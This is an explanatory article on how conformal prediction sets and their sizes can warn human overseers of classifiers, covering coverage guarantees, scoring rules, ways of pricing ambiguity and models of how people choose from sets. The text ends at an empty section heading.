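# Prediction sets as a warning to human overseers: set size, ambiguity and easily confused classes

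## What is a prediction set, and how could it warn a human?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of categories, or labels. It might sort photographs by the animal they show, or pictures of skin by the disease. Most classifiers output only the label they give the highest probability. A classifier can instead output a prediction set, which contains every label that remains plausible at a chosen level of error. One photograph may yield {fox squirrel} and another {fox squirrel, marmot, beaver}. The set size is the number of labels in the set, and a set with one label is a singleton. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label.

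Each input still has only one true label, unlike in multi-label classification, where an encyclopedia article, for example, can belong to several categories at once. *Set-valued classification*, a survey by Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021), notes that the two are often confused. It also explains why sets are useful. Single-label classifiers err less than 1% of the time on handwritten digits, but the survey put the error of leading models at around 20% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Part of that error comes from the pictures themselves. Some show several objects, and in others the object is so obscured that even an expert could not name a single right label.

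The easiest way to produce a prediction set is to return the five most probable labels every time, as the official ImageNet competition did. But five is an arbitrary number for a clear photograph of one animal, and because the length of the list never changes, it carries no information. Methods that let the size vary have to balance how often the set misses the true label against how many labels it holds. An older scheme, classification with a reject option, lets the classifier decline to answer. Chzhen and colleagues treat it as a special case of set prediction, in which a set with exactly one label is a definite answer and any other set is a refusal.

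A prediction set whose size varies can give a human overseer both a shortlist and a warning. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, illustrate the shortlist with a doctor who has limited time for each patient's photograph of a skin condition, and whose list of candidate diagnoses might otherwise depend on the cases she happened to see last week. The warning comes from the set's size. Sets grow when the model is uncertain or the image is hard, so Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, treat set size as an indicator of the model's certainty. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, suggest using this signal automatically, with a classifier that needs more compute taking over only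 when a lighter one returns a large set. Human oversight could work the same way, with a person in place of the second classifier.

Using a prediction set as a shortlist can conflict with using it as an alarm. A shorter set makes a better shortlist, provided it still contains the true label, but the set works as an alarm only if it is long whenever an input is hard for the classifier.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

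Conformal prediction is a method for building sets that reach a chosen average coverage. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it needs no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, sets aside some labelled examples, called calibration examples, that are not used in training.

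We start with a trained image classifier, 99 calibration photographs and an error level of 0.1, which allows the prediction set to miss the true label in one case out of ten. Each photograph's score is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. The score is 0.03 if that probability was 97% and 0.90 if it was only 10%, so a high score means a bad mistake.

We then sort the 99 scores from low to high. The threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of calibration examples, α is the error level and the brackets mean rounding up. Here n = 99 and α = 0.1, so the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90 and the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85.

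Suppose the classifier receives a new, unlabelled photograph and assigns 0.62 to fox squirrel, 0.21 to marmot, 0.09 to beaver and the remaining 0.08 across the other labels. We score each label as though it were the true one and keep those that score below the threshold. Fox squirrel scores 0.38 and marmot 0.79, so we keep both. Beaver scores 0.91, which is above the threshold, and the other labels score even higher. The prediction set is therefore {fox squirrel, marmot}.

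The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 99 calibration examples together with the new one would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this assumption. Scoring the new photograph with its true label, whatever that is, gives a hundredth score. If no scores tie, exchangeability makes this score's rank among the hundred equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The true label enters the set exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which happens with probability 90/100. In general, coverage without ties lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which here is between 0.90 and 0.91.

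The coverage guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, though a bad classifier needs larger sets to reach the same coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets are random samples of the labels, just large enough to include the true label at the required rate. The guarantee does depend on exchangeability, which can fail when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to see different patients, because the old calibration examples no longer resemble the new cases. Where new labels are available, the remedy is to calibrate again on examples from the new source.

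### An average, and over what

The promised 90% is an average in two respects, and both matter to someone who has one case on the desk.

The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. Once a team has drawn its 99 calibration examples, the threshold is fixed, and that system's long-run coverage is some number near 0.90. According to Angelopoulos and Bates's formula, this number follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. One hospital's system could easily cover 87% of cases and another's 93%, even if both followed the procedure correctly. With 1,000 calibration examples, coverage typically falls between 0.88 and 0.92, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about that many.

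The guarantee is also an average over inputs, which is called marginal coverage. In their example, group A is 90% of the population and group B is 10%. If the sets always contain the true label for group A and never for group B, coverage is 90% and the guarantee holds. Conditional coverage would require 90% for each individual input, and no method can guarantee that in a useful form without assumptions about the data. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, cite the proof that, with continuous inputs, a method that guaranteed conditional coverage for every distribution would have to return the complete list of labels.

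Users overlook this. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that present the sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty, a mistake they compare to the common misreading of a 95% confidence interval. The mistake is serious for a warning system because a singleton for a patient in group B would look as safe as any other singleton but would be wrong every time.

### Three scores and what they do to set size

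The guarantee holds for any score, so the designer can choose freely, and the choice largely determines how big the sets are and when they grow. Three scores are the most common in the literature on image classifiers. In what follows, p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to label y on input x, and p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the same probabilities in descending order.

The least ambiguous set-valued classifier, or LAC, comes from Sadinle and colleagues. Its score is the one in the worked example:

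s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x)

A label enters the set if its probability is above a threshold, which is the same for every input (0.15 in the example). Sadinle and colleagues proved that if the probabilities are the true ones, no other rule with the same error level gives a smaller average set size, which they call ambiguity. This makes the rule ideal for producing a shortlist.

The fixed bar can also leave the set empty. If the classifier gives each of ten labels a probability of 0.10, none reaches 0.15, so the set is empty even though the classifier is highly uncertain. No set in the example can hold more than six labels, because seven probabilities of 0.15 add up to more than one. As uncertainty grows, set size under LAC can therefore rise and then fall to zero. Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, attribute LAC's empty sets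 to such high-uncertainty inputs. Sadinle and colleagues give other causes: a high permitted error level, classes that are easy to tell apart, and anomalies that fit no known class. An empty set may therefore mark a very strange input or an easy one that just missed a very high bar. One repair from Sadinle and colleagues replaces each empty set with the single label an ordinary classifier would choose. This respects the error level but removes the warning, because an anomaly then gets a set of one label. Where detecting ambiguous cases matters, they instead recommend lowering the bar gradually until no empty sets remain.

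Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, object to the fixed bar because it treats easy and hard inputs alike, which often leads to poor conditional coverage. Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets or APS, starts from an imaginary classifier with perfect probabilities. If three labels have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the target is 0.9, one takes labels from the top until the total reaches 0.9, which needs two of them. Real probabilities are unreliable, so calibration has to find the right total. The score of a label is the running total at the point where the label joins:

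s(x, y) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ, where y is the k-th most probable label

For a new input, APS adds labels to the set from most to least probable until their total probability reaches the threshold. In the example with probability spread evenly over ten labels, APS with a threshold of 0.95 returns all ten, whereas LAC returned none. This plain version of APS never returns an empty set. The original version adds a random draw to hit the target exactly, and it can return an empty set. With the probabilities above and a target of 0.5, it does so one time in six.

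The trouble with APS is length. With ResNet-152, a standard image classifier, APS needed 10.4 labels on average to reach 90% coverage on ImageNet, while lists of practically constant length needed 2.63. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the excess to the bottom of the ranking, where hundreds of labels have tiny probabilities and their order is mostly chance. When the true label of some calibration examples sits down there, the threshold rises and the sets swell. Their regularized version, RAPS, charges for rank:

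s(x, y) = p₁ + … + pₖ₋₁ + u·pₖ + λ·max(0, k − r)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1 that smooths the jump from one label to the next, r is the number of labels allowed without a penalty, and λ is the penalty for each further rank. With λ = 0 the formula is APS. With the penalty, average set size fell from 10.4 to 2.11 at the same coverage.

Their results by set size show that a heavy penalty makes set size less useful as a warning. Without any penalty, 552 of 20,000 images received more than 100 labels. With λ = 1 and five free labels, no set had more than five, so images that had produced hundreds of candidates were hard to distinguish from moderately difficult ones. Coverage in the largest remaining size group was 83%, though overall coverage was still 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between shorter sets and a useful warning. A light penalty, with λ between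 0.001 and 0.01, gave more even coverage across set sizes than APS did, so some regularization can shorten the sets and also improve the warning.

### The person who receives the set

How a prediction set affects a decision depends on what the person is allowed to do with it. Earlier systems suggested one label and left the expert to judge when to trust it, and research had found no reliable way to prevent misplaced trust. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed removing that judgement by requiring experts to choose from the set. At a low error level, the set rarely omits the true label, but it is long and the choice is hard. Raising the error level makes the choice easier, but the true label is missing more often, and whenever it is missing the expert is certain to be wrong.

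Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, call this arrangement strict. Under lenient use, the system encourages the person to answer from the set but permits any other label. If the set is empty, a strict system can offer the full list of labels. In their experiment with 2,751 participants, strict use produced more accurate answers than lenient use. That result is an average, so the sets may still have led some people to wrong answers when they would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, studied this kind of harm and found a trade-off between it and accuracy. Strict use also weakens the warning, because a person who suspects that the whole set is wrong cannot choose a label outside it. A footnote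 in the 2022 proposal acknowledges that experts should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

A prediction set is harder to choose from when it contains labels that the person tends to mix up. A confusion matrix records these mix-ups. It has a row for each true label and a column for each possible answer, and each cell gives the share of cases with that true label that received that answer. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and the other cells measure confusability, which is how often one particular label is mistaken for another. Straitouri and colleagues use the confusion matrix of people working without help to estimate how often those people would choose correctly from a given set. A classifier also has a confusion matrix, which may differ from the human one.

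A large set can also have different causes that call for different responses, and the set's size alone doesn't show which cause is present. Hagos and Lundström distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the data and which no further training can remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model and can be reduced. Class overlap is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, because the input could reasonably receive several labels, and annotators tend to disagree about it. If a set is large because the model has seen too few examples of some animal, a person who knows the animal can identify it at once. But when the cause is a blurred photograph, the person may not be able to identify the animal either, and a better photograph would help more than a second look.

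Two equally small prediction sets can differ greatly in how hard it is for a person to pick the right label. Suppose a classifier sees two photographs of huskies and returns {husky, malamute} for the first and {husky, tabby cat} for the second. Both sets contain the true label, and a rule that sends large sets to a human would treat them alike. Almost anyone could pick the right label for the second photograph at a glance, but the first may be too hard for anyone who doesn't know sled dogs.

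## What does ambiguity mean, and how is its cost measured?

The literature uses "ambiguity" in several senses, and whether {husky, malamute} is more ambiguous than {husky, tabby cat} depends on the definition. Sadinle and colleagues define ambiguity as average set size, so these two sets, with two labels each, are equally ambiguous.

Lorieul, Joly and Shasha (2021), in *Classification Under Ambiguity*, use "ambiguity" to describe the input instead. Their examples are photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten categories. Each shows a single object, but the resolution is so low that human annotators disagree about what it is. This kind of ambiguity is class overlap, and it is present in the photograph before any classifier processes it.

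In work on classifiers that may decline to answer, ambiguity refers to a region of possible inputs. In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) consider two classes, such as healthy and high-risk patients, and learn a separate acceptance rule for each. Each rule may reject at most a fixed share of the patients who truly belong to its class. The classifier abstains when both rules accept a patient, and they call this overlap the ambiguous region. They look for the pair of rules that minimizes the probability that a patient falls in this region, an approach they trace to a 2014 paper by Jing Lei.

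With two classes, this probability is almost equivalent to expected set size. A patient whom both rules accept has a set of two, so the expected size is one, plus the probability of the overlap, minus the probability of an empty set. With more classes, the two measures diverge because size also depends on how many labels overlap. Neither one measures confusability, the property that makes the husky and the malamute hard to tell apart.

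Set size also depends on factors other than the input, such as the chosen error level and the amount of training data. In an example from Sadinle and colleagues with three partly overlapping classes, some inputs received an empty set at an error level of 20% for each class. At 10%, fewer did, and sets with several labels appeared. At 5%, on the same data, no sets were empty and more were large. Kalan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the ambiguous region a learner finds exceeds the smallest possible one by an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the excess takes about four times the data.

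There is no standard measure of ambiguity cost, and different penalties for leaving more than one label open lead to different prediction sets. Chzhen and colleagues compare eight ways of trading set size against error and stress that none is uniformly better than the others.

### A price for each label

Sadinle and colleagues pose the problem as follows, where C(X) is the prediction set for input X and Y is the true label:

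minimise E|C(X)| subject to P(Y ∉ C(X)) ≤ α

LAC solves this problem by using a single probability threshold. Suppose a classifier sees only two photographs, equally often, and its probabilities are correct. For one it gives fox squirrel 0.96 and marmot 0.04. For the other it gives husky 0.55, malamute 0.35 and wolf 0.10. Admitting any one of these five labels adds half a label to the average set size and half of that label's probability to coverage. Admitting labels in order of probability, as a single threshold does, therefore reaches a coverage target with the fewest labels. Fox squirrel, husky and malamute together give 93% coverage, which meets a target of 90% with an average of 1.5 labels. No two labels reach 90%, and any other three cover less than 93%.

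The threshold is the same for both photographs because a point of coverage counts equally whichever photograph it comes from. If one photograph is more common, each of its labels adds proportionally more to both average set size and coverage, so the coverage gained per unit of size is still the label's probability. Sadinle and colleagues derive the general result from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem about statistical tests that also relies on ranking by such a ratio. The threshold is set so that the true label's probability falls below it in a share α of cases.

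Lorieul and colleagues reach the same rule by putting an explicit price on labels. If missing the true label costs 1 and every label in the set costs λ, the expected loss on an input x is

P(Y ∉ C(x)) + λ|C(x)| = 1 + Σ (λ − p(y | x)), summed over the labels y in C(x)

Adding a label lowers this loss exactly when its probability is above λ, so every threshold implies a penalty for each extra label. The threshold of 0.15 in the earlier fox squirrel example means that one more label on the list is as bad as a 15% chance of leaving out the true one. A designer who asks for 90% coverage never states this penalty, because the calibration data determine it.

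The penalty is linear, so the tenth label adds as much to it as the second. That may be reasonable when doctors have to check each candidate diagnosis with specialised tests, a case Lorieul and colleagues mention. It is less obviously reasonable when a person only has to read the list. According to Chzhen and colleagues' survey, a cap on average set size also leads to a single threshold, while a cap on the size of every set leads to a list of fixed length. If the limit is instead on the error for each input, the best rule includes as many of the top labels as that input requires.

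Using a single threshold for all labels can give poor coverage of rare classes. Sadinle and colleagues describe two overlapping classes, one of which accounts for 95% of cases. A rule with good overall coverage almost always includes the common label when it is correct, but it may seldom include the rare label when that is correct. They propose a separate error limit for each class, and the best rule then has a separate threshold for each label. For someone watching for an uncommon disease, coverage of that disease matters more than the average size of the set.

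Measuring ambiguity by average set size also explains the empty sets of the previous section, which are given to inputs in what Sadinle and colleagues call the null region. An empty set adds nothing to the average, so the optimisation leaves an input without labels whenever it can reach the required coverage with fewer labels elsewhere. Filling each empty set with one label is nearly optimal by the same measure, because the resulting average size exceeds the smallest possible without empty sets by at most the probability of the null region. But the measure doesn't count the warnings lost by filling them. Kalan and colleagues' convention has a similar effect. They allow inputs that neither rule accepts to go to class 0, so a patient who resembles neither group would get a definite answer. This leaves their measure of ambiguity, the probability of the ambiguous region, unchanged.

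### A charge for anything longer than a singleton

A different charge looks only at whether the set has more than one label:

P(|C(X)| > 1)

Vovk and colleagues proposed the M-criterion, the share of prediction sets with two or more labels, in 2005. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, argue that it often reflects practice better than average set size, since a set with two or more labels may require a person to step in. If every such set goes to a person, the M-criterion is the share of cases that person handles. Adding a second label to a set then gives the person another case to review, while adding a third creates little extra work.

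Wang and colleagues combine the two penalties. They derive a new score from the problem of minimising P(|C(X)| > 1) + λE|C(X)| at a required coverage, and use it in split conformal prediction. For a single input, the method considers sets made of the k most probable labels. Each set has a penalty of λk, plus 1 if k is greater than one. A label's score is the smallest reward per unit of coverage that makes the label worth including.

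The husky photograph shows how this changes the sets. With λ = 0.1 and the same probabilities as before, adding the husky costs 0.1 for 0.55 of coverage, or about 0.18 per unit of coverage. Adding only the malamute next would cost 1.1 for 0.35 of coverage, or 3.14 per unit. Adding the malamute and the wolf together costs 1.2 for 0.45, or 2.67 per unit. Because this is lower, the two labels enter together, and the set goes straight from {husky} to all three labels. The pair {husky, malamute} never appears, though it would with λ = 1. In a simulated ten-class example from Wang and colleagues, the set jumps from one label to seven.

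In tests on ImageNet, tissue images and multiple-choice questions answered by language models, the method produced more singletons than the scores behind LAC and APS, in some cases by over 20%, with little effect on average size. This is a clear gain for someone who wants short answers, but it is harder to defend when set size serves as a warning, because the inputs are no easier than before. In the example, the set stays {husky} until the penalty reaches 2.67, even though that answer is wrong 45% of the time. The coverage guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it holds only on average.

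### Rewards for a set that contains the truth

The penalties so far ignore whether the set contains the true label and rely on the coverage constraint to limit errors. Utilities combine set size and correctness in one number. The simplest, discounted accuracy, gives a set C a score of 1/|C| if it contains the true label and 0 if it does not. A correct set of two labels scores 0.5, and a correct set of three scores 0.33. This is the expected accuracy of a person who picks a label from the set at random.

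A classifier that maximises expected discounted accuracy never needs to return more than one label, even when several are plausible. The expected reward for its top k labels is the average of their probabilities, which can't exceed the highest of them. For the husky photograph, {husky} has an expected reward of 0.55, {husky, malamute} 0.45 and all three labels 0.33. Discounted accuracy can still be used to score sets that another method has produced.

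The usual answer is to pay more than 1/|C| for a correct set, on the ground that a user is better off knowing about the doubt than receiving a random guess. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, describe a popular family of such utilities, whose properties Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá studied in 2012:

u(C, y) = (θ + (1 − θ)/|C|) · 1/|C| if y is in C, and 0 otherwise

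When θ = 1, this score is discounted accuracy. A two-class set that contains the true class scores (θ + 1)/4, which is 0.65 when θ = 1.6 and 0.80 when θ = 2.2. These two settings are known as u65 and u80. A three-class set that contains the true class scores 0.47 under u65 and 0.60 under u80.

The extra reward makes it worthwhile to report doubt. Under u65, the expected score for the husky photograph is 0.55 with a singleton, 0.90 × 0.65 = 0.585 with a pair and 0.47 with a triple, so the classifier should return {husky, malamute}. Under u80, the pair scores 0.72, which widens its lead. If only two labels are possible, a classifier that maximises u65 returns both whenever its top probability is below 0.65, and one that maximises u80 does so below 0.80. In this case, a user who sees a pair learns that the classifier's top probability is below a threshold that someone chose in advance.

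With the same probabilities for the husky photograph, discounted accuracy leads to a set of one label, u65 to two, and the singleton-optimised score to one or three. An overseer therefore learns little from a set's size without knowing how the method that produced it penalises ambiguity.

All these utilities reward a correct set according to its size alone. Tran and colleagues give a practical reason. A fully general utility needs a number for every combination of possible set and true label, which is (2^K − 1) × K numbers for K labels. Three labels need 21 numbers, and ten need 10,230. Letting the reward depend only on size reduces this to one number per size.

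### When some mistakes are worse than others

Size-based rewards treat all misses alike, even though some can matter much less than others. Tran and colleagues describe a drone that photographs crops and calls an expert when it detects a leaf disease. If each expert handles all the diseases of one kind of plant, a wrong diagnosis is still useful when it brings the right expert. A loss matrix can express this by setting a separate penalty for each combination of true and reported label.

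Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, combine a loss matrix with a charge for size. They used the records of 3,434 people in a Canadian research network to distinguish Parkinson's disease, an atypical group made up of related and other neurological conditions, and healthy controls. The records were very incomplete: for the median participant, 75.6% of the entries were missing. They set these penalties:

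| Recorded diagnosis | Reported as Parkinson's | Reported as atypical | Reported as healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Atypical | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Healthy | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The loss of a set is the smallest penalty among its labels, plus 0 if it has one label, 0.5 if it has two or 1 if it has all three. For a person in the atypical group, the loss is 4 for {Parkinson's}, 4.5 for {Parkinson's, healthy}, 0.5 for {Parkinson's, atypical} and 1 for the set of all three.

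The most probable diagnosis was right for 89.29% of test records, but for only 10.33% of those in the atypical group. Conformal prediction sets built from the same probabilities contained the recorded diagnosis for 93.35% of records overall and 98.05% of the atypical group, with an average of 1.846 labels. Reporting the single diagnosis still had the lower expected cost, 0.706 against 0.848. Bi and colleagues calculated these costs from predicted probabilities, taking the worst result for each record across 21 combinations of models and assumptions about the missing data, an approach similar to max-min decision rules.

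The size penalty decides this comparison. Each label after the first adds half a point, so the conformal sets, which average 1.846 labels, incur 0.423 for size. The remaining 0.425 of their cost is the penalty for wrong diagnoses, about 40% less than the 0.706 for single labels. With a penalty below about 0.33 per extra label, the ranking would reverse. Bi and colleagues also tried a rule that adds labels to a set when this lowers the expected cost. Its cost was 0.587 with an average of 2.035 labels, and about 0.52 of that was the size penalty. This low cost is unsurprising because the rule selects its sets by the same measure. Bi and colleagues say that they chose the penalties for the study and that the resulting costs are not evidence of clinical utility. A hospital would need to know how much an extra diagnosis burdens its doctors and patients before it could conclude from such figures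 that one label is better than two.

### Four sets under six charges

The table below scores four possible answers to a photograph of a husky. The last column uses Bi and colleagues' size penalties with an invented loss matrix, which assigns a loss of 1 to calling a husky a malamute and a loss of 5 to calling it a tabby cat. Lower is better for size, the M-criterion and the loss, and higher is better for the three utilities.

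| Prediction set | Size | More than one label (M-criterion) | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 | Loss matrix plus size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {husky} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {husky, malamute} | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| {husky, tabby cat} | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| {malamute} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two pairs score the same in every column. The size-based measures are equal because both pairs have two labels and include the true one. The loss matrix sets penalties for particular labels, but Bi and colleagues' formula uses only the smallest penalty in the set, which is zero whenever the set contains the true label. This amounts to assuming that the person always picks the least harmful label available. The matrix makes a difference only when the true label is missing. {malamute} then gets a penalty of 1 and {tabby cat} would get 5, while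 the utilities give both 0.

Taking the average penalty instead of the smallest would separate the pairs, but in the wrong order. A person who picked at random would lose 0.5 on average from {husky, malamute} and 2.5 from {husky, tabby cat}, before any penalty for set size. The second pair would look worse, although hardly anyone would mistake a husky for a cat. The average leaves out the probability that a given person picks each label, which a human confusion matrix supplies. Penalties based on how similar the labels are would also separate the pairs.

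The bottom row shows another weakness. By size and by the M-criterion, a wrong singleton scores as well as a right one. The utilities correct this but give every wrong set 0, so {malamute} scores the same as {malamute, wolf}. An overseer would prefer the larger set, because it at least gives a reason to check the photograph. The loss with a size penalty favours {malamute} instead. If calling a husky a wolf also has a loss of 1, the total is 1.5 for {malamute, wolf} and only 1 for {malamute}, so the size penalty counts against a needed warning.

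### Asking users how much imprecision they will accept

The choice between u65, u80 and other options depends partly on taste and partly on the application. In *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) say they know of no earlier practical method for finding the right value. They propose inferring a user's θ from a few comparisons between classifiers.

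The procedure restricts θ to values from 1 to 3. Below 1, a classifier would return only single labels, and above 3, a correct pair would be worth more than a correct single label. The procedure starts at the midpoint, θ = 2, where a correct pair is worth 0.75. The user chooses between two classifiers that would be equally good at that value. For example, a precise classifier might give the right single label in 80% of cases, while a more cautious one gives the right single label in 65% and a pair containing the right label in another 20%. With a pair worth 0.75, both score 0.80. A user who prefers the cautious classifier must value a correct pair at more than 0.75, so θ lies between 2 and 3. The next comparison tests θ = 2.5, and each answer cuts the remaining range roughly in half.

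Lopes de Souza and colleagues doubt that people without training in classification can judge such percentages. They instead show the user actual cases, each with its true label and the two classifiers' predictions, and ask which classifier did better overall. An algorithm draws labelled examples one by one and keeps those that bring the sample closer to the intended balance. Across six datasets, each round needed 4 to 12 examples. Five rounds needed 32 to 42 in total, which seems a manageable amount of work for an expert.

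These tests used a simulated user with a fixed θ of 1.4 that always answered according to the formula. The procedure recovered that value on all six datasets, so the search works if the answers are consistent. Lopes de Souza and colleagues leave to future experiments the question of whether people answer consistently. This matters because a single mistaken answer makes the procedure discard the half of the range that contains the true value, and later rounds search only what is left.

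The method also requires the user's preferences to depend on set size alone, which Lopes de Souza and colleagues give reason to doubt. Suppose the true label is car, and one classifier returns three vehicles, including the car, while another returns the car and an animal. The second set is smaller, but they see no guarantee that a user would prefer it, since the three vehicles are related. They also suggest that a user might prefer a wrong set with several labels to a wrong single label, because the longer set signals that the prediction is unreliable. No value of θ represents either preference. Where particular errors would be catastrophic, they say that one would also have to elicit the value of different sets, which would require the large table of numbers that size-based penalties were meant to avoid.

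## Why can a smaller set be harder to decide from?

A person may have to guess between the labels in {husky, malamute} but can easily choose between those in {husky, tabby cat}. Measuring this difference requires knowing which mistakes the person tends to make. Straitouri and colleagues, who proposed that experts must choose from the set, built a simple model of that choice from the human confusion matrix. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) used the same model in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* to work out which set gives a person the best chance of being right. In some cases no conformal method can produce that set, because the set omits a likely label that the person would confuse with others.

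### A model of how people choose from a set

The model starts from the answers a person gives when working alone and keeps only those that the set allows, in the same proportions. Suppose someone looks at many photographs of huskies without help and answers husky for 60% of them, malamute for 30%, wolf for 8%, and tabby cat and fox squirrel for 1% each. If the set is {husky, malamute}, the person picks husky in 60/90 of cases, or 67%. If the set is {husky, tabby cat}, the ratio is 60 to 1, and the person is right 98% of the time. Adding fox squirrel to that second set lowers accuracy only slightly, to 60/62, or 97%, so a set of three labels can be much easier to decide from than a set of two.

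In general, let C(a | y) be the share of cases with true label y in which the unaided person answers a. The probability that the person picks label a from a set S is then

P(a | y, S) = C(a | y) / Σ C(b | y), summed over the labels b in S

This is a version of the multinomial logit model, one of the most popular models of how people choose among options. In its usual form, each option has a numerical preference, and the chance of choosing it is proportional to the exponential of that number. Straitouri and colleagues use the logarithm of C(a | y) as the preference, which gives the formula above. The model assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so if a person picks husky twice as often as malamute from one set, the ratio is the same in every other set that contains both.

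When the system builds the set, it doesn't know the true label. The expected accuracy is therefore an average over the labels that could be true, weighted by the classifier's probabilities:

accuracy(S) = Σ p(y | x) · C(y | y) / Σ C(b | y)

The outer sum runs over the labels y in S, and the sum in the denominator runs over the labels b in S. Labels outside the set contribute nothing, because under strict use the person cannot choose them. Adding a label lets the person be right when that label is the true one, but the person may also pick it by mistake when another label is true. Whether accuracy rises depends on how probable the new label is and how often the person picks it by mistake.

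In this model, removing a wrong label from a set known to contain the true label can never lower accuracy. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found the same pattern in real answers, where people did better with smaller sets unless the images were very easy. But their sets were nested, meaning each shorter list was the top part of a longer one, so their result doesn't imply that {husky, malamute} is easier to decide from than a set of three labels that nobody would mix up.

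Straitouri and colleagues used the model to choose the error level. With m calibration examples, only m different thresholds are possible, so the system can try them all. It estimates the person's accuracy for each threshold on labelled examples, subtracts a margin for sampling error and keeps the best. In one artificial task, a simulated expert and a classifier were each right half the time alone and 68% of the time together. Another test used CIFAR-10H, which contains about 50 human answers for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The expert's accuracy rose from 94.7% alone to 99.0% with the system, while the classifier alone scored 96.4%. The best list of fixed length gave 98.0%. No real expert used the system in these tests. Straitouri and colleagues simulated the choices with the model, using a confusion matrix taken from real answers.

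In their artificial tasks, the best error level was lower for more accurate experts, which made the sets larger, because a skilled person can cope with a longer list. If a designer tunes the error level to the overseers, set size depends on their skill as well as on the input. Two hospitals with the same classifier could then see sets of different sizes for the same scan because their doctors differ in skill.

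### The best pair omits the likeliest label

De Toni and colleagues show with an example of three labels that choosing the right error level may not be enough. The classifier's probabilities are correct, and the person answers as follows when working alone:

| True label | Probability | Person answers 1 | Person answers 2 | Person answers 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
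| 3 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

This person cannot recognise label 1 and guesses when it is true. The person also gives label 1 by mistake in 40% of the other cases, but never confuses labels 2 and 3 with each other. The formula gives these accuracies for the seven possible sets:

| Set | Right when 1 is true | Right when 2 is true | Right when 3 is true | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
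| {1} | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| {2} | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| {1, 2} | 0.40 × 1/2 = 0.20 | 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| {1, 3} | 0.40 × 1/2 = 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.40 × 1/3 = 0.13 | 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The sets {1, 2} and {2, 3} each contain two labels, and {1, 2} has the higher coverage, 0.75 against 0.60. Yet the person is right in only 41% of cases with {1, 2}, compared with 60% with {2, 3}. With {2, 3}, they pick the true label whenever the set contains it.

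The bottom row is also the person's accuracy without help, since a set of all three labels rules nothing out. Compared with that, the set {1, 2} lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points, even though it shortens the list by a third. The set {2, 3} raises accuracy overall. Without label 1, the person loses the 13% of cases that lucky guesses used to get right, but no longer gives label 1 by mistake, which adds 24%.

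A conformal method that ranks labels by the classifier's probability can return only the empty set, {1}, {1, 2} or {1, 2, 3}. Any threshold low enough to admit label 3 also admits label 1, so no error level produces {2, 3}. The best a conformal method can do here is return all three labels, which doesn't help.

Accuracy can also fall and then rise as a set grows. De Toni and colleagues change the example so that, when label 1 is true, the person picks it only 20% of the time and each of the other two labels 40% of the time. Accuracy is then 0.40 for {1}, 0.34 for {1, 2} and 0.44 for all three. The effect of adding a label depends on which labels are already in the set. Adding label 3 to {1} lowers accuracy by about 0.12, while adding it to {1, 2} raises accuracy by about 0.10.

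### Searching for the best set

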